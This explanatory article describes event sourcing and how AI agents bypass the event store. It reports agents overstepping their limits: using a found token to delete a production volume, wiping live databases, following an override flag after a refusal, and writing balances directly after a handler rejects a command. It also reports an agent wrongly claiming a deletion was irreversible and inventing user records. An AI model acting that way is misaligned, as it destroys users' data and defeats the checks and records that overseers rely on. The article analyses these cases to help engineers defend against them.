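# AI agents that bypass the event store: direct writes and unmodelled operations

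## How event sourcing records change, and how a change can escape the record

Event sourcing is a way of building software in which a system stores each change to its data as a separate, permanent entry and computes all current values from those entries. Most business software instead keeps the latest value in a table and overwrites it with each update. In an event-sourced system, the list of entries is the source of truth, and the tables that people and programs read are copies that the system can delete and recompute. The pattern suits work such as banking or insurance, where somebody may later ask how a number came about, but the list can only show this if every change goes through it. An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, can break this condition if it has broad access to a company's systems. It can change the tables, the list itself or a connected service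 without going through the usual process, and the list is then no longer a true history.

*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) gave an early description of the pattern and noted that bookkeeping already worked this way, since an account's entries log every change to its value. *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014* (Young, 2021) makes the same comparison with a bank balance. The balance is the sum of all past transactions, so a bank and a customer who disagree can add them up. If the balance were only a column in a table, they would have nothing to check it against.

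Suppose a shop grants a customer 500 of credit on account A-17, and the customer then spends 120. The system stores each of these as an event, an immutable record that something happened in the business.

| Position | Event | Balance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit granted 500 | 500 |
| 2 | Credit spent 120 | 380 |

The events are stored in the event store, also called the log, which is an append-only database. Programs add events at the end and leave the existing ones unchanged. An event's position is its sequence number in the log. A real log would have events from many other accounts in between. The log contains no balance, so the 380 is calculated, and the right-hand column is there only for the reader. If the shop finds a mistake, it appends a correcting event, much as an accountant writes a reversing entry instead of erasing the old one.

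### From command to table

A command is a request that the system may refuse. In *CQRS Documents*, Young asks programmers to phrase commands in the imperative ("spend 120") and events in the past tense ("credit spent 120"), because it makes no sense for a system to refuse something that has already happened. The purchase on A-17 goes through five steps.

1. The checkout program sends the command "spend 120 from A-17" to the command handler, the code that checks commands and appends the resulting events.
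2. The handler reads the account's events from the log. There is one so far, "credit granted 500", so the balance is 500. It applies the shop's rule that nobody may spend more than their balance, and 120 passes.
3. The handler appends "credit spent 120" at position 2. Along with the event it sends the position of the last event it read for this account, which was 1.
4. The projector, a program that reads new events and updates tables from them, reads the event at position 2 and changes A-17's row in the balance table from 500 to 380.
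5. The customer's web page reads the balance table and displays 380. A table like this one is a projection, or read model.

Microsoft's *Event sourcing*, a current reference for software architects, describes much the same sequence, but adds that most implementations first put the events on a queue, from which a separate program writes them to the store.

The position that the handler sends in step 3 guards against conflicts between commands that arrive at once. If a second command, to spend 450, had arrived at the same time, the balance of 500 would have covered either purchase but not both. Whichever event reaches the store first takes position 2, and the store refuses the other because the account's last event is no longer at position 1. If the 450 event is refused, the handler reads the log again, finds a balance of 380, and rejects the command. Rejected commands leave no events in the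 log. arc42's *Event sourcing*, a short entry in a reference work on software quality, includes this position check in the basic pattern.

Between steps 3 and 4, there is a usually brief period when the log already has the purchase but the balance table still has 500. This is not an error, because a projection is correct "as of" a position, and 500 is the right balance as of position 1. A well-designed projector stores the position next to the value so that readers can tell an old number from a wrong one.

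### State as a function of events

The calculation behind all this fits on one line:

state after event *n* = *f*(state after event *n* − 1, event *n*)

Here *f* is the rule for applying a single event. For A-17 it adds the amount of a grant and subtracts the amount of a purchase. Starting from zero, event 1 gives 0 + 500 = 500 and event 2 gives 500 − 120 = 380. Functional programmers call such a calculation a left fold, and Young describes current state as a left fold over past behaviour. A projection at position *n* is then a function of events 1 to *n* and of nothing else:

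projection at position *n* = *g*(event 1, event 2, …, event *n*)

Different choices of *g* give different tables from the same history. One gives the balance, 380. Another could give the total each customer has spent, which for A-17 is 120. The shop could add that table years later and fill it starting from the first event. A long history makes the calculation slow, so systems often save the state at some position and calculate from there. The saved state stays valid because the events before it never change.

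If state depends on the events and nothing else, a replay must not use outside data that has since changed. Fowler gives the example of an exchange rate: if a program processes an event on 5 December and somebody replays it on 20 December, the replay needs the rate from 5 December. A program that looks up the current rate can produce a different balance on each run. The usual solution is to store the rate with the event, or to save the outside system's response and reuse it on replay. Otherwise, a table can differ from a recomputed version of itself even though nobody has edited either one.

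### When the log can settle a disagreement

The formula computes a number from whatever events it is given. Without event 2, it returns 500, with no sign that anything is missing. The log therefore has to meet two conditions before anyone can rely on the number.

Completeness means that every change has an event. Fowler says the key to event sourcing is that all changes to the system's objects start from events. An event missing from the log cannot be recovered from it later. Cratis, which makes an event-sourcing product, warns in its documentation that when users rebuild a table, replay "cannot invent a value that was never recorded".

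Validity means that every event passed a command handler. This condition is easier to overlook, since many systems, such as web analytics, compute tables from a stream of events without checking where the events came from. Verraes (2019), in *Eventsourcing*, reserves the term "event sourcing" for systems that treat the stored history as the single source of truth and also use it to enforce their rules on new events. The system applies those rules only once, when it appends an event. A projector that reads "credit spent 120" subtracts 120 without checking whether the purchase was allowed, and it should not check, because the shop's rules may have changed since. An event that skips the handler is therefore never checked against the rules. If "credit spent 400" reached position 3 this way, the projector would write a balance of −20.

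A complete and valid log is authoritative, so any copy that disagrees with it is wrong. If the row for A-17 contains 500 as of position 2 and the log gives 380, the shop deletes the row and lets the projector rebuild it from the log. Fowler also allowed for the current state to be the official record, with the log used only for audit. In that case, a disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong, and somebody has to find out.

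### What an agent can reach

Neither condition follows from the formula, and an ordinary database does not enforce them either. The handler's rules are in the handler's code, and the database treats the handler like any other program that connects and sends statements. It checks the caller's credential, which is a password, key or token that it accepts as proof of what the caller may do. Anyone who holds a credential with write permission on the balance table can therefore write to it without going through the handler.

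OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, describes an agent as a model that has external tools and can plan and carry out a task on its own. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then decides on the next step. A tool call may only read a file, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, points out that it can also change data in outside systems, run code or set off something irreversible.

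An agent that handles customer complaints for the shop might hold an administrator's credential for the database. It could send a command to the handler or run an SQL statement against the table. Either way, it makes a single tool call and gets a success message.

### Three kinds of bypass

A bypass is a change to something the log should account for, made without going through the command handlers. Three forms of bypass follow from the two conditions.

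**A projection changes with no event.** The customer returns the goods, and the agent restores the credit by changing A-17's row from 380 to 500. The log is now incomplete because it has no record of the return. The projector writes to this table all day, so this write stands out only because no event lies behind it. The value 500 isn't suspicious either, since the row also held 500 just before the projector processed the purchase. Only the position separates the two cases, because a row with 500 as of position 1 is out of date, while a row with 500 as of position 2 is wrong.

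**Events enter or change without a command handler.** The agent treats the log as the authoritative record and inserts a row, "credit granted 120", directly into the event store. The events correctly add up to a balance of 500, but no code has checked whether the return took place, whether someone had already credited it, or whether this account may receive more credit. The agent might also change the 120 in event 2 to 0. That breaks completeness as well as validity, because the purchase happened and no event now records it accurately.

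People altered stored records long before AI agents existed. Young (2017), in *Versioning in an Event Sourced System*, recalls a colleague at a betting company who placed a bet on six consecutive races, watched the first four, and then used his maintenance access to edit the stored bet so that it named the four winners. The company's system scanned the tickets after the fourth race and passed the altered one as a possible winner. The fraud was discovered in 2002 only because long shots won and left his tickets, worth about $3.1 million, as the only winning ones. The scan compared tickets with the results, so it could not detect that a ticket had been changed. Young's remedy is storage hardware that physically cannot overwrite data. This would have prevented the edit, but it does not stop someone from adding a false event at the end.

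**The agent performs an operation that no event type describes.** The shop's system has two event types, for granting and for spending credit. The agent might instead refund the 120 to the customer's bank card through the payment company's service, delete the storage volume with the receipts, or change the setting that caps account credit. For these unmodelled operations, there is no command the agent could have sent and no event a handler could have appended, so strict instructions to go through the handler would not have helped. Outside services are a likely place for this because, as Fowler observed, most of them do not use event sourcing themselves. After the card refund, the log and the balance table both show 380, so comparing them would not reveal that the customer has the money.

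Writes of the first two forms are direct writes. Whether a change counts as a bypass depends on what the shop wants its log to cover. Changing the colours of its website, for example, would normally not count.

### The agent's own log is a different log

Most agent frameworks, the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls, also log every step the agent takes, but this log does not replace the missing event. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry defines fields for an identifier, the arguments and the result. For the refund, the entry might have the full SQL statement as its argument and "1 row updated" as its result. An engineer can learn a good deal from that, but not that the row had contained 380 or that the reason for the change was a return. If the agent had run a script called fix_balances, the entry would have the script's name and "done".

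*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that someone can reconstruct from it. For example, if the entry for a database call leaves out the query's arguments and the data returned, the log scores well on coverage, but nobody can work out from it what happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs and outputs, while fewer keep the permissions under which an agent acted.

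Even the logged arguments can mislead, because they record what the model sent, which may differ from what ran. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands from coding agents that six developers at one company used on Windows. They replayed each command with a harmless stand-in for the program that would have executed it, and compared the text it received with what the model had written. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Where the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. These figures cover only shell commands on Windows, so they are weak evidence of how often a dedicated database tool goes wrong. However, an agent that reaches the database through a command-line program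 is exposed to the same fault, and its log would contain the statement as the model wrote it.

Even a perfect agent log would be outside the formula. The projector does not read it, no command handler has checked its entries, and rebuilding the balance table from the event store would give 380 whatever the log contained about a refund. Some newer frameworks do apply event sourcing to the agent itself. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one in which every tool call and its response is an event. The framework can rebuild the agent's working state from those events, but not the shop's accounts.

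## What a single direct write does to an event-sourced system

Account A-17 has two events in the log, which give a balance of 380. Suppose the customer complains that the shop promised a goodwill credit of 50 for a late parcel and never paid it. An agent that handles complaints finds the promise in the customer's emails. With its administrator's credential, it runs one statement against the balance table:

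```
UPDATE balances SET balance = 430 WHERE account = 'A-17';
```

The database reports one updated row, and the customer's web page displays 430. The promise was real, so the customer ought to have that balance, but the log still gives 380. According to Microsoft's *Materialized View*, an entry in its guide for software architects, an application never updates such a table directly. The agent has recorded the payment only in a table that the shop can delete at any time.

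### A purchase the screen allows and the handler refuses

The customer now tries to buy something for 400. The command handler computes a balance of 380 from the log and refuses the purchase. The customer sees a balance of 430 next to a message saying that it does not cover 400. The log does not record the attempt, as with any refused command.

*Counterexamples regarding consistency in event sourced solutions (Part 3)* (May, 2021), by a business software developer, describes the same symptom, in which the system rejects commands based on state that differs from what the user sees. In May's case, a projector applied a business rule that the command side lacked, so developers could find the cause by reading the projector's code, but an agent's direct write leaves no trace in the code.

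A handler that decided from the balance table would read 430 for A-17, accept the purchase and overdraw the account by 20. The position check would not stop it, because the agent's write added no event and the account's last event is still at position 2. *Accessing Read Models from the Write Side*, an introductory article, advises against deciding from such a table because it may lag behind the log. It recommends adding up the account's events or keeping a small separate summary just for the handlers. But in *Projections - Idempotency and event order*, a thread on the forum of Kurrent, which makes an event store, a developer plans a projection of bank balances to run business checks against.

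### Subtracting and overwriting projectors

The shop's handler does use the log, so it rejects the 400 and the account stays at position 2. The customer then buys something for 30. The handler appends "credit spent 30" at position 3, and the log gives 350. What the customer sees next depends on how the shop's programmers wrote the projector.

A subtracting projector takes the amount from the event and the old balance from the row:

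```
UPDATE balances SET balance = balance - 30, position = 3
WHERE account = 'A-17';
```

The row contained 430, so it now contains 400. The error of 50 persists through every later event. After another purchase of 100, the log would give 250, but the table would contain 300. The projector also sets the position to 3, so the row looks freshly computed.

An overwriting projector needs an event that carries both the change and the resulting balance, such as "credit spent 30, balance 350". The handler calculated the 350 from the log, and the projector copies it into the row, replacing whatever was there. This erases the agent's correction, and no program reports an error. The customer saw a balance of 430, spent 30, and now has 350.

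| Step | Log gives | Table, subtracting projector | Table, overwriting projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| After position 2 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Agent's direct write | 380 | 430 | 430 |
| "Credit spent 30" at position 3 | 350 | 400 | 350 |
| Rebuild from the log | 350 | 350 | 350 |

Programmers choose between the two designs for a different reason, which is that a projector may receive the same event twice. In the bank balance example from *Guide to Projections and Read Models in Event-Driven Architecture* (Dudycz, 2023), subtracting a payment twice gives a wrong balance, while writing the resulting balance twice does no harm. Including the balance makes the event larger and ties the program that produces it more closely to those that read it. But a real balance may depend on taxes and policies, and Dudycz doubts that every reader should repeat that calculation.

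Dudycz generally recommends storing the last handled position and skipping any event the projector has already processed. This makes a subtracting projector safe against repeats, but it doesn't help with the agent's write, which left the position at 2. An overwriting projector removes the write only when the account's next event arrives, so a customer who buys nothing for a year sees 430 for a year. If a shop runs both kinds, its web page could display 400 while its phone app displays 350.

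### What a rebuild erases

A simple rebuild empties the table first and ends at 350 with either kind of projector. Dudycz also describes a rebuild without downtime, which fills a second table, switches the queries to it and archives the first. The archived table still contains the 400.

Teams rebuild tables for ordinary reasons, such as adding a column or fixing a fault in the projector's code. The customer's 50 can therefore disappear months after the complaint, during a change unrelated to A-17. The log should take precedence over the table only if it is complete, and this one lacks the goodwill credit.

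People caused the same trouble by hand before agents did. Part 2 of May's series describes a first responder who fixes broken data in SQL when a projection fails. To reproduce the table, a later rebuild needs the same edits at the same positions. If somebody runs the agent's statement on A-17 between positions 2 and 3 of a rebuild, the subtracting projector arrives at 400 as before, but if they run it after position 3, the balance becomes 430 and the customer wrongly gets the last 30 back.

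May accepts such a patch in an emergency, when a stopped projection is costing the company money, as long as a proper solution follows soon. May warns against carrying the patched rows over into the next version of the table, because the team then has to keep fixing data by hand.

Before a rebuild, somebody could compare the row with a recomputed one and find the difference of 50, but not the reason for it. *Fixing bugs in Event Sourcing is hard, for real?* (Dudycz, 2026) describes an invented hotel booking where the reason matters. A software fault has overcharged a guest for tourist tax, and the correct total is 881. An employee has already settled with the guest by phone at 839, taking an extra 42 off the room price as goodwill. A script that recalculates every affected booking would put the total back to 881, giving the guest a third total after the original overcharge and the agreed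 839.

In Dudycz's event-sourced version, the employee's correction is an event with a name and a reason, so the script can skip the booking and leave it for a person to review. In an ordinary table, a fault and a deliberate correction are both "a number in a column". The 400 on A-17 has the same problem even though the shop uses event sourcing, because nothing in the row shows whether the shop owed the credit or a bug or a thief added it.

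### How the false balance enters the log

So far, the log has only been missing an event. Suppose the shop also sends monthly statements and has an event type for them. At the end of the month, before any rebuild, the statement job reads 400 from the subtracting projector's table and sends a command to issue a statement for that amount. The handler checks that the account exists and has had no statement this month, then appends "statement issued, 400" at position 4.

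The event has the right type and fields, and it passed a command handler. It correctly records that the customer received a statement showing 400, but the balance is wrong because the earlier events add up to 350. The handler accepted the wrong balance because it had no rule for recomputing the amount.

A rebuild now repairs only part of the damage. The balance table returns to 350, since the rule for balances ignores statements. Any table the shop computes from statements, such as a year-end report, will contain 400 again after every rebuild. The log now contains both figures for A-17. Part 4 of May's series warns that inconsistencies spread as programs use the data, and that with two sources of truth it becomes hard to tell which is wrong.

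Software frameworks support this route on purpose. Cratis' *Read models in commands* explains how a handler can take a projection as input when "the event you produce is computed from the state". This is convenient and works as long as the projector is the only program that writes to the table.

Part 1 of May's series describes a related case, where an automated process reacts to events but looks up further facts in a projection that lags behind, so it might email contractors about deadlines that are no longer theirs. May's remedy is to have the process build the state it needs from the same ordered events that trigger it. A statement job written that way would have computed 350 from positions 1 to 3, and the agent's write would not have reached the log.

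### Subscribers, undo and the audit trail

Other programs subscribe to the event store to learn about changes. According to *Pattern: Event sourcing*, an entry in a catalogue of software designs, the store delivers each event to them when a service saves it. A direct update to a table saves no event, so the store has nothing to deliver. If the shop's accounting software keeps a total of the credit owed to customers, it counts A-17 at 350 while the customer sees 400. Subscribers first learn of the higher balance from the statement for 400.

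Undoing the change causes a less obvious error. Suppose a manager decides that the customer should not have had the 50. Microsoft's *Event sourcing* gives a compensating event as the only way to undo a change, so the manager has the handler append a grant of −50. The log never contained the original 50, so the balance computed from it falls from 350 to 300. The subtracting projector lowers the row from 400 to 350. The customer has lost 50 of their own credit, but the screen shows 350, the balance the account should have.

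A rebuild before the manager's command would have correctly removed the 50, but it would also have removed every other direct write in the table, including any the shop wanted to keep. Fowler points out that "add $10" can be reversed by subtracting $10, while "set to $110" doesn't include the earlier value. The agent's statement took the second form, so it can't be reversed without finding the old value elsewhere. The old 380 can still be recovered from the log because the agent changed a projection, but a value that isn't computed from events could not be.

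The damage to the audit trail matters most when somebody has to explain the account later. In Dudycz's hotel example, each event carries the time, the user, an identifier that leads back to the command, and the version of the software that wrote it. For a direct edit, Young's chapter *Whoops, I Did It Again* says you can only hope that triggers on the table captured the change, who made it and why. A trigger, a small program that the database runs on each write, can save the login name, but an agent may share its login with the support staff. The trigger can save the reason for the change only if somebody supplied one.

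Young also asks where a business owner would look six months later for a list of all the customers such an edit affected. On A-17, an employee who investigates the refused purchase of 400 finds two events and a correct refusal. Nothing in the log identifies anyone who could explain the 430.

### An event appended without checks

The agent could have avoided most of these effects by appending "credit granted 50" to the event store. The log would then give 430 at position 3, the projector would add 50 to the row, and the subscribers would receive the event. The purchase of 400 would go through, and a rebuild would also give 430.

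Suppose the shop limits goodwill credit to 25 unless a manager approves more. The handler would have refused a command to grant 50, but the store accepts an event that grants it. No program can reject the event afterwards, as Ayende explains in *The role of domain model with CQRS / Event Sourcing*. Rebuilding the projection doesn't reveal the problem, because the log contains the same unauthorised credit.

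Agents can already write directly to an event store. Kurrent offers a server that connects AI assistants to its event store through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to tools. Ujhoodha's *Introducing the KurrentDB MCP Server for AI-powered Development* gives an example in which a user asks for a new "OrderPlaced" event with an order number, a customer, an amount of $125.99 and three items. The assistant calls a tool that writes the event to the stream without going through a command handler, and the store reports success.

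The request in that example contains no user ID, yet the event has one, user-567, which also appears in an event from the announcement's earlier example of reading a stream. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that an appended event can name the wrong user. A direct write to the balance table does not have this weakness because it leaves no name in the audit trail. The example call also has no argument for the expected position, which the position check needs.

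The announcement advises trying the server in a development environment first. Kurrent's current documentation, *MCP Servers*, says to give the login in the connection settings only the permissions the agent should have, and it describes no other access control.

Engineers append events by hand too. Young considers this workable for corrections in smaller systems, but notes that existing programs cannot process a new type of event until somebody updates them. If the agent had called its event "goodwill credit given", a handler and a projector that skip unknown types would both have left the balance at 380, so the customer could not have spent the credit even though it was in the log.

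If the agent instead edits an existing event, the log becomes wrong and the table stays right. Suppose it changes the 120 at position 2 to 70, so that the log adds up to 430. The projector has already processed that event and does not read it again, so the table still contains 380, the correct balance after the purchase of 120. One of the main objections to editing in Young's chapter *Why can't I update an event?* is that nothing notifies the programs that acted on the old version. Anyone who compares the log with the table and trusts the log will rebuild the table to 430 and overwrite the evidence of what the customer actually spent.

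## Why agents write around the log: incidents and experiments

The agent in the previous section ran one SQL statement when it should have sent a command. Several public incidents and one experiment help explain why agents do this. The table lists five causes, from best to least documented, and gives an example of each using account A-17 with a balance of 380.

| Cause | Example on A-17 |
|---|---|
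| A strong credential is within reach | The agent's own login can only read, but it finds an administrator's password in a settings file. |
| The agent mistakes the environment | It sets the balance to 500 for a test while connected to the live database. |
| The permitted path refuses | The handler rejects a goodwill credit of 50 because the limit is 25, and the agent writes 430 into the table. |
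| The table is visible and the direct path is short | The agent finds a column called "balance" and updates it without looking for a command. |
| No command covers the task | The customer returns goods worth 120, and the shop has no command for returns. |

The credential lets the agent bypass the event store, and the other four causes can prompt it to do so. Most of the incidents involve several of these causes.

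### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental firms, kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume with a single request.

The company's founder, Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

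Railway's version of events agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token was valid for the whole account, the widest access level Railway offers. The agent sent it to Railway's API with a deletion request. Railway's server checked the token and ran the deletion, as it would have for a deployment script.

In Railway's web dashboard, the same deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it until then. Through the API, it took effect immediately, and customers could not undo it. The shop's goodwill limit has the same gap because it applies only to callers that go through the command handler.

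Crane wrote that the volume's backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it, which left a copy three months old. PocketOS resumed operating from that copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from calendars, emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. In the A-17 card refund, the payment company's records and the shop's log also disagree, but PocketOS's database had once contained the missing entries.

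Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the API call had only made the volume's backups look unavailable to the customer.

Railway then changed the API so that volume deletions through it also wait 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that the company has delayed the deletion of backups too. These changes protect the data but do not produce an event. If the shop's agent deleted a volume of receipts and a manager restored it the next day, the log would contain neither the deletion nor the restoration.

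The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that it did not, and that customers had asked for them for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, which existed at the time, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. In both accounts, the token the agent used could do far more than change domains. With a token limited to domains, the request would have failed whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

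### Production taken for a test copy

PocketOS also illustrates the second cause. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what led to the call, because models produce such explanations after the fact. The circumstances support the explanation, however, since the task concerned staging and the volume contained paying customers' live production data.

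A case three months later is clearer because the mistake is visible in the command itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal project on 28 July 2026. The developer had given the agent access to the database, which was hosted on Supabase.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of database tables through a series of migrations, files of SQL commands that each change the structure by one step. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, says that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent ran a command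 to compare two versions of the structure and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's posts, lists losses including almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. After a few minutes the agent stopped and reported that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

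After wiping the database, Prisma started to rebuild it from the project's migration files, which were out of date. Two tables, one for blog posts and one for API keys, had been added to the live database without a migration, so they disappeared entirely. The migration files were supposed to record every change in structure, much as an event log records every change in data. The missing migrations caused no loss until the files were replayed.

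An older and better-known case had a similar cause. In July 2025, an agent of Replit, a service for building software by describing it, deleted data from the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted that an agent working "in development" had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent had first claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but SFist (2025) reports that Replit restored the database from a backup.

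Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing records, and *AI goes rogue* (The Economic Times, 2025) reports his figure of more than 4,000 fake users. Masad's admission concerned the deletion, not the fake users. In an event-sourced system, a rebuild would remove such users if the agent had written them into a customer table, but would recreate them if it had appended them as events.

The Supabase case came a year after Replit's and involved a much stronger model, so better models have not eliminated this kind of mistake. We can't tell from these cases whether it has become rarer, because nobody has published a count of how often agents work on live databases without incident.

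### An error message that names the way round

When a command handler or a tool refuses a request, the agent receives the refusal as text and chooses its next step. The PocketOS deletion began this way, when staging rejected a credential.

According to Madden, earlier versions of Prisma stopped when an agent ran a command that would destroy data, but the error message named the option that would override the stop: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to make the command finish without an error will tend to follow that advice. Madden traces one such case to a request to change a single field in a database schema. It ended with 87 dropped tables, because a settings file pointed at the production database and the tool did not check for this.

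Older versions of Prisma also suggested a complete reset whenever the database was in a state the tool could not manage. Madden's post advertises a new version without these features, so he had a reason to emphasize the old one's faults. Still, companies seldom describe their own error messages as a cause of data loss, which makes the account more credible.

Agents also work around limits in tasks unrelated to databases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact.

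On A-17, the customer has a written promise of 50, but the handler rejects the command because the limit is 25. If the error message includes the option of a manager approving more, the agent has a proper next step. If the message is only "command rejected" and the agent also has an SQL tool, the most direct way to complete the task is to edit the balance table. The 430 in the table then records a change that the shop's rules had already rejected. That is more serious than a write by an agent that never tried the handler, although the two rows look identical.

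Agents write around the log less often than public cases suggest, because the news doesn't cover agents that accept a refusal and report it to their users.

### What models write when they can see the tables

An agent with SQL access can list the tables and their columns. In the shop's database it would find a "balances" table with columns for the account, the balance and the position. The schema doesn't include the limit on goodwill credit or the rule that only the projector should write to the table. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested what language models do when they can see a schema but the rules are kept elsewhere.

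Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, used a database for a university, with separate tables for persons, students and instructors and others for course content. They chose six constraints, rules that the data must satisfy but that the schema did not declare:

- An identifier must be unique across the three tables of people, and so must an email address.
- An identifier must be unique across the tables of posts, texts and videos, and so must a name.
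- An instructor may advise at most five students.
- All people with the same role must have the same access profile.

For each of the six constraints, they wrote one concrete request to insert or change data. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra five times each for the SQL, which made 60 trials. They ran all 60 trials once without mentioning the constraints and once with all six listed in the prompt.

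Without the list, all 60 responses were bare statements with no check, and each would silently break the rule if run on data where the rule mattered. With the list, the responses varied widely.

| Response with the constraints stated | Trials | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Silent restriction | 40 | If the rule would be broken, the statement changes nothing and gives no error. |
| Check, then raise an error | 15 | Two writers at the same moment can both pass the check, unless the statement also takes suitable locks. |
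| No check | 4 | Same as without the list. |
| Empty response | 1 | No SQL to run. |

The 40 silent restrictions would protect the data from most violations, but an agent could mistake a blocked write for a successful one. On A-17, the equivalent would be a statement that subtracts 400 from the balance only if the balance is at least 400. With a balance of 380, the statement updates zero rows, and the database treats this as a success. An agent that does not read the row count would tell the customer that the purchase went through.

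The 15 responses with an error message have a different weakness, which is that two simultaneous statements can both pass the balance check. Suppose that A-17 still has 500, and one statement spends 120 while another spends 450. Both find a balance of 500 and subtract from it, so the account ends at −70. The event store's position check refuses the second event, but a direct write to the table has no such check unless its author builds one. Only one of the 60 responses used PostgreSQL's general solution, a strict isolation mode combined with retries. Some took locks that were too broad, and the most extreme response locked seven of the eight tables to insert one row. Others took locks that work only if every other writer uses the same ones.

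For the unique identifier of a person, the SQL averaged 16 words when the prompt omitted the constraints and 153 when it listed them. This gives some idea of how much shorter the direct path is without the rules.

Kalumin and Deshpande read and classified the SQL, so the races between simultaneous writers are potential faults, not corrupted data that they observed. The models had no command to send and no application code to look up, so the results show what a model writes when it can only write directly, not how often an agent that could also send commands would choose to do so. The experiment had no human group, and a programmer given a schema without constraints and asked for one INSERT statement might have written a bare INSERT too.

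The 60 trials also amount to fewer independent ones, because five answers from one model to one prompt are close to repetitions. If all 60 were independent and a model added a check with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no checks would be (1 − *p*)^60. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 4.9%, so the true rate would probably be lower than that. If each of the twelve pairs of model and request counts only once, the same calculation with 12 trials gives an upper limit of about 22%.

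Even 22% would mean that most direct writes ignore rules the model has not been told about. The most important rule in an event-sourced system, that only the projector may write to the table, is normally one of these. A team can put this rule in the agent's instructions, but the second half of the experiment suggests that doing so changes the agent's behaviour without making it reliable. Crane's experience was similar. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules and concluded afterwards that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Kalumin and Deshpande draw a related conclusion, that the database itself should enforce the constraints.

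### Tasks without a command

No public account describes the last cause, an agent writing to the database because it looked for a proper command and found none. The argument for it is based on how event-sourced systems work and on what people have done in the same position. For example, the first responder in May's series repaired tables in SQL when a projection failed.

The shop has commands to grant and to spend credit, but none for returns. To handle the return on A-17, an agent that follows the rules can grant 120, which correctly raises the balance from 380 to 500. But the log then records a gift from the shop instead of a return, and a table of customer spending would still show 120 for A-17, although the customer kept nothing. If the shop caps the credit it grants to one account at 500, the handler would refuse the grant, because A-17 has already received that much. The agent can then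 either leave the customer without the money or write the new balance directly to the table.

Madden similarly assumes that an agent will never need to edit the database by hand in Prisma's new version, because it has a complete set of commands for changing tables. This is a design goal, and the post gives no measurements of whether agents behave that way.

An engineer who investigates a single direct write can often tell from the agent framework's log of tool calls whether it followed a refusal. If the handler refused a command, the log would contain the rejected command shortly before the SQL statement. If the log contains only a search through the available tools, or no attempt at all, a missing command or a visible table is the more likely cause. The remedies differ, because adding commands does not help with an agent that had a suitable one and ignored its refusal.

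### The objection that administrators always did this

The betting-company employee in Young's story and the first responder in May's series both changed records directly without an agent. These cases don't show that agents add nothing new, or that a company can trust an agent with direct write access because it trusts its administrators with it.

Much of this is right. In every incident above, a person with the same credential could have sent the same request, and the software would have accepted it. Madden calls these failures of tools that affected people first and that agents merely run into faster. People had deleted databases with Prisma's reset command before any agent did.

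Railway sees a larger difference between people and agents. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows the reason for it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A person also knows what "production" means for a business, and tends to stop and ask for help after noticing a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor the changelog offers data for these claims, and Railway had an interest in an explanation that went beyond problems with its own API. The Supabase case is a counterexample to the claim that agents carry on, since that agent stopped within minutes and reported the damage.

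Two other differences are easier to defend and matter more for a log. If an administrator changes A-17's row to 430, a colleague can ask them about it next month. May's tolerance for emergency patches depends on somebody remembering to make a proper fix later. But an agent's session ends, and a new session can only generate a plausible answer to the same question from whatever records exist. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a backup could restore the data it had just deleted.

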